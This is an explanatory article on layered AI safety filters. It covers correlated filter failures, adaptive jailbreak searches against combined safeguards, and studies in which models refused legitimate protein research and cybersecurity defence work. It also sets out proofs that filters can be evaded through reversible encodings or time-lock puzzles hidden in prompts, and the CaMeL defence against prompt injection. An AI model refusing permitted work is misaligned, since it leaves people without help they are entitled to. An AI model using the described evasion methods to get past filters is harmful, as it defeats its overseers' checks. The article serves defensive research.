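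Even when two filters err independently, adding the second may not be worthwhile if harm is rare. In a service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the second filter would stop nine more harmful exchanges and wrongly block about 9,900 more legitimate ones. If the operator instead blocked only what both filters flag, and their errors were independent, wrongful blocks would fall to 0.01% of legitimate exchanges, but misses would rise to 19% of harmful ones. Anthropic's two-stage check on coding actions similarly accepts more misses to reduce wrongful blocks.

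### Do different filters miss different things?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a good filter should block. One filter was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, which involves no AI. The others were language models that judged each action. Two of the pairs come close to the 10% example:

| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
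|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two language models jointly missed nearly five times as many harmful actions as they would have if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang could not establish why the judges fail together. Some actions are harder to judge than others, which explained 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how it was calculated.

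A filter's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to other filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern list, the list's own miss rate fell by 20%. But the list added no more to a group of three judges than before, because the judges already caught everything the extra rules caught.

An added filter has to be good at the task as well as make different errors from its partner. The pattern list missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from areas its rules did not target. It would let through about half of such actions that its partner missed, even if the two filters' errors were independent.

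The operator also has to decide whether referring a harmful action to a human reviewer counts as catching it. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The higher rate is the relevant one if there is no reviewer to act on the referrals.

Yang's results come from a fixed set of actions that nobody revised to get past the filters, and the samples were too small to prove that the pattern list and the judges are independent.

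### When someone looks for the overlap

Suppose a harmful request can be worded in 1,000 ways, and two filters each miss 100 of them, including ten that both miss. An attacker who adapts will look for those ten, because at least one filter blocks every other wording. Independent errors make the ten harder to find, but the average miss rate doesn't measure how much harder.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Their automated search reworded 100 harmful requests, tailoring them to the defences. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against a guard model. Of the other six safeguards, only one clearly lowered the success rate, to 65%.

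The researchers then removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards together. In separate attacks, 47% of the requests had got past every one of the six, so the predicted success rate against the combination was 47%. The measured rate was 57%. The six together still did better than the best of them alone, but by less than half the expected margin. Each of the four pairs they tested did no better than its stronger member. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the six together let through 6.3% of the requests, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

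Several of these filters worked well on other inputs. A probe that blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests blocked none of the 100 reworded ones. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked every request that ended in machine-generated gibberish but none of the fluent ones. The guard model held up better, with attacks succeeding only 3% of the time, but a different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

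Two filters may fail on the same request because that request is easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard and found that it tended to succeed on the same requests each time, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation between their failures, so much of the overlap came from differences between the requests rather than from anything the safeguards had in common.

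Safety engineers have long recommended using several protections in case one fails, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends it, arguing that no single technique is dependable enough, though it covers AI safety techniques in general rather than filters. The evidence on filters supports a limited version of this advice. Yang found that, in a fixed test, a very different kind of filter catches mistakes that another filter misses, and Cunningham and colleagues found the same for Anthropic's probe and classifier. Neither result shows that a combination will stop a persistent attacker.

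The evidence that such attackers can defeat layered defences is also narrow. Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked one added defence at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a real combination, but they used small, old models and several filters that were nearly useless from the start. The GAO's investigators got past the layered safeguards of four current products, in one test each. A strong combination could still make attacks slow and expensive, as Anthropic's red-teaming results suggest its own system does.

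Adding weak filters also makes a system refuse more harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, and adding the guard model raised this to 26%. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from each safeguard's own refusals that all seven together would refuse 60%, but the combination refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven change the model's input instead of just blocking it, so they can cause refusals that appear only in combination. One of these, a system prompt that encourages refusal, raised wrongful refusals to 39% by itself without making the search less successful. Refusal rates would be lower for ordinary customers, because few of their questions sound dangerous, but an operator still has to test the combined system on legitimate requests as well as attacks.

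### Legitimate work that filters block

Scientists and security professionals often have to ask questions that sound dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research. Each of 47 tasks came in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. The models' refusal rates on these identical requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

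A high refusal rate didn't mean good judgement. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model separated the riskiest version from the harmless one, using

J = share of riskiest requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It refused more requests but detected no more of the riskiest ones, so the additional refusals were of harmless requests. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a shared filter rather than from each model's own reasoning.

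The risk levels were based on official lists of dangerous organisms, so refusing the riskiest version isn't always right. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might help neutralise it. The tests also date from May 2026, before Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 real requests from a cybersecurity competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help with 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems harder to attack, 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software and zero for requests to analyse logs.

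The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of those that didn't. The claim itself was partly responsible, because the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed it. By contrast, claiming permission usually worked for the hackers in Cisco Talos' records. The models in Campbell and colleagues' study date from 2024, which may explain some of the difference.

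Newer models have produced similar complaints. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and any stolen passwords in-house.

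Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that such refusals slow defenders down while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their model refuses and to have another ready. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, but following this advice doesn't require buying one. Few security teams could replace a model in the middle of an attack as easily as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models.

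Safeguards also interrupt smaller jobs. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in his product before the safeguards stopped the work. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, thinks researchers often can't tell whether a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A filter meant to allow defensive work therefore blocks some of it if it forbids every trial attack.

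These accounts show that legitimate work can be blocked when someone is in the middle of an emergency. But they come from people with a reason to complain, and they don't show how often newer models block legitimate work.

### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer programmes that check who a user is and loosen some cybersecurity safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is meant to make defensive work easier while still preventing data theft, malware creation and unauthorised testing.

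Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised trial attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
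| Specialized Access | Authorised trial attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | None |

Verification changes the base rate of misuse. If nearly everyone in a group does legitimate security work, a strict threshold produces mostly false alarms, so the developer can reasonably loosen it for that group. Verification also gives the developer a named person or organisation to investigate afterwards.

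A passport can confirm who a user is but not what they intend to do. An approved employee can misuse the access, and a thief can steal the account. Anthropic therefore requires stronger login protection, limits the number of users at the two higher levels and bans some activities, such as extortion, for everyone.

The requirements for Red Team Access exclude some legitimate users. Independent researchers can't apply, even if their work is authorised. A security firm needs separate approval before it can use its access for clients. Individuals have to provide government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also retains participants' data to monitor misuse, although organisations already exempt from retention for its most advanced models can keep that exemption for internal work. techtipsy's complaint that applicants lose every such exemption is therefore too broad,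 but his objection to handing over a passport to fix his own product still applies.

Anthropic warns that even after approval, permitted work may still trigger refusals and classifiers. InternetUA reports complaints that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after verification. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the checks to those banks run on customers, where unusual behaviour attracts scrutiny. People paid to carry out trial attacks have to behave in ways that look malicious, so their ordinary work can attract the same scrutiny.

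Although a two-day wait is short for an application, it is long for a company under attack, so a security team would have to enrol before it needs the access.

### What theory rules out

Two theoretical papers show that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch everything, so better filters would not remove the need for such compromises.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a classic result from computer science. The theorem implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, as a perfect filter for malicious software would have to do. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

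Their second argument does apply to text of limited length. Suppose two people have agreed that "Your invoice is attached" means "She is out tonight." A filter that reads only the sentence about the invoice can't know that it reveals someone's movements. The argument makes two assumptions:

- The model can follow a user's instructions to rewrite its answer with any reversible code.
- The user may know how to reverse the code, and the filter doesn't.

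For any acceptable text, some code would then turn a forbidden text into it. A filter that must never let forbidden meaning through therefore has to treat every acceptable text as forbidden, so it must block everything or allow everything.

This conclusion holds only if the filter must be certain. A real filter can accept a small risk that a sentence about an invoice is a coded message. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, so it may see the user's instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues reply that these instructions could amount to a program, and that in general the only way to find out what a program produces is to run it.

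They add that someone can ask for harmless parts of a forbidden answer in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. Each part is allowed on its own, so even a filter that classified every answer correctly would let them all through. They suggest measures from computer security, such as controlling who has access and monitoring users. An operator could also restrict the model to answers approved in advance. This would make a general chatbot much less useful but might suit a billing assistant that handles a few dozen kinds of request.

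*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that have less computing time than the model they guard. Operators usually want such filters because one as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and might itself need a filter.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get N, picks a number x and hides a message with

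s = x^(2^t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Without the primes, the only known way to find s is to square x, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in a row. Using more computers doesn't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker knows the primes and can use a shortcut.

Suppose a harmful request is locked inside such a puzzle, and the puzzle is hidden in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with time for t steps can recover the request and act on it, but a filter that must decide much sooner can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which every much faster filter fails in this way. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter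 can't examine the model's internal workings while in use. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal vectors, so the result doesn't apply to it.

Checking the output doesn't fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues also prove that when harm is hard to recognise, a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

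The researchers designed the model in the main proof to solve the puzzle and obey, and they call its behaviour contrived. A real model might fail to solve the puzzle, or solve it and refuse. They defend such constructions by pointing out that weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Neither paper estimates how often filters fail. The proofs apply equally to a filter that misses one harmful request in a billion and one that misses half of them. The hackers in Cisco Talos' records didn't need cryptography, so improving ordinary filters is still worthwhile. But the proofs give operators a reason to distrust any vendor that guarantees a general-purpose filter will catch everything.

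### Controls outside the model

An operator can get some guarantees by limiting what the system can do instead of trying to recognise harmful text. The simplest way is to restrict its permissions, for example by not giving the billing assistant a refund tool.

Permissions are less useful when the assistant needs the tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant allowed to send email can be tricked into sending confidential data in a plausible message. So the software also has to check what the assistant is sending and where that information came from.

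CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by separating the user's instructions from untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. Suppose a customer uploads an invoice and asks the billing assistant to refund a duplicate charge:

1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program to find the duplicate charge, look up the customer's account and send the refund there.
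2. A "quarantined" model reads the invoice and extracts the charge. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records the source of every value.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the company's rules. One rule might require that the account number come from the company's own records.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the money elsewhere, the privileged model never receives that instruction, so it can't add a step to the program. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, so the company needs another rule that compares the amount with its billing records.

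*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, the test in which Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search defeated most detectors. This is strong evidence that the design works, although Nasr and colleagues did not run their search against CaMeL.

Papers differ on how much usefulness is lost. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that of an unprotected system, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". But across systems that enforce fixed rules in this way, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed has fallen by up to 30%. Some legitimate actions break a rule, and some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If a customer asks the assistant to do whatever an attached letter requires, the plan depends on text that the system doesn't trust.

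The software can ask a person to approve an action that the rules forbid. This recovers some of the lost tasks, but relying on it often is risky, because testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The protection also depends on correct rules and on correct records of where data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Systems with several agents need further work, because an instruction planted in one agent's database can reach another agent as if it were an ordinary message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to such systems and predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning.

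Checking against rules suits actions because an action has definite parts. A refund has an amount and a destination, and a program can check both against a rule without understanding the conversation. Whether a paragraph is dangerous depends on its meaning, so a person or another statistical filter has to judge it. A planted instruction could still make the quarantined model write a false summary of a document, and CaMeL would deliver that summary unless a rule forbade it.

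CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it defends against prompt injection but not jailbreaks. Permissions can keep the billing assistant from revealing another customer's address by denying it access to her records, but they can't remove what the model learned in training. If a customer asks how to break into a house, the assistant can answer without using any tool, so only a refusal or a classifier can prevent that answer.
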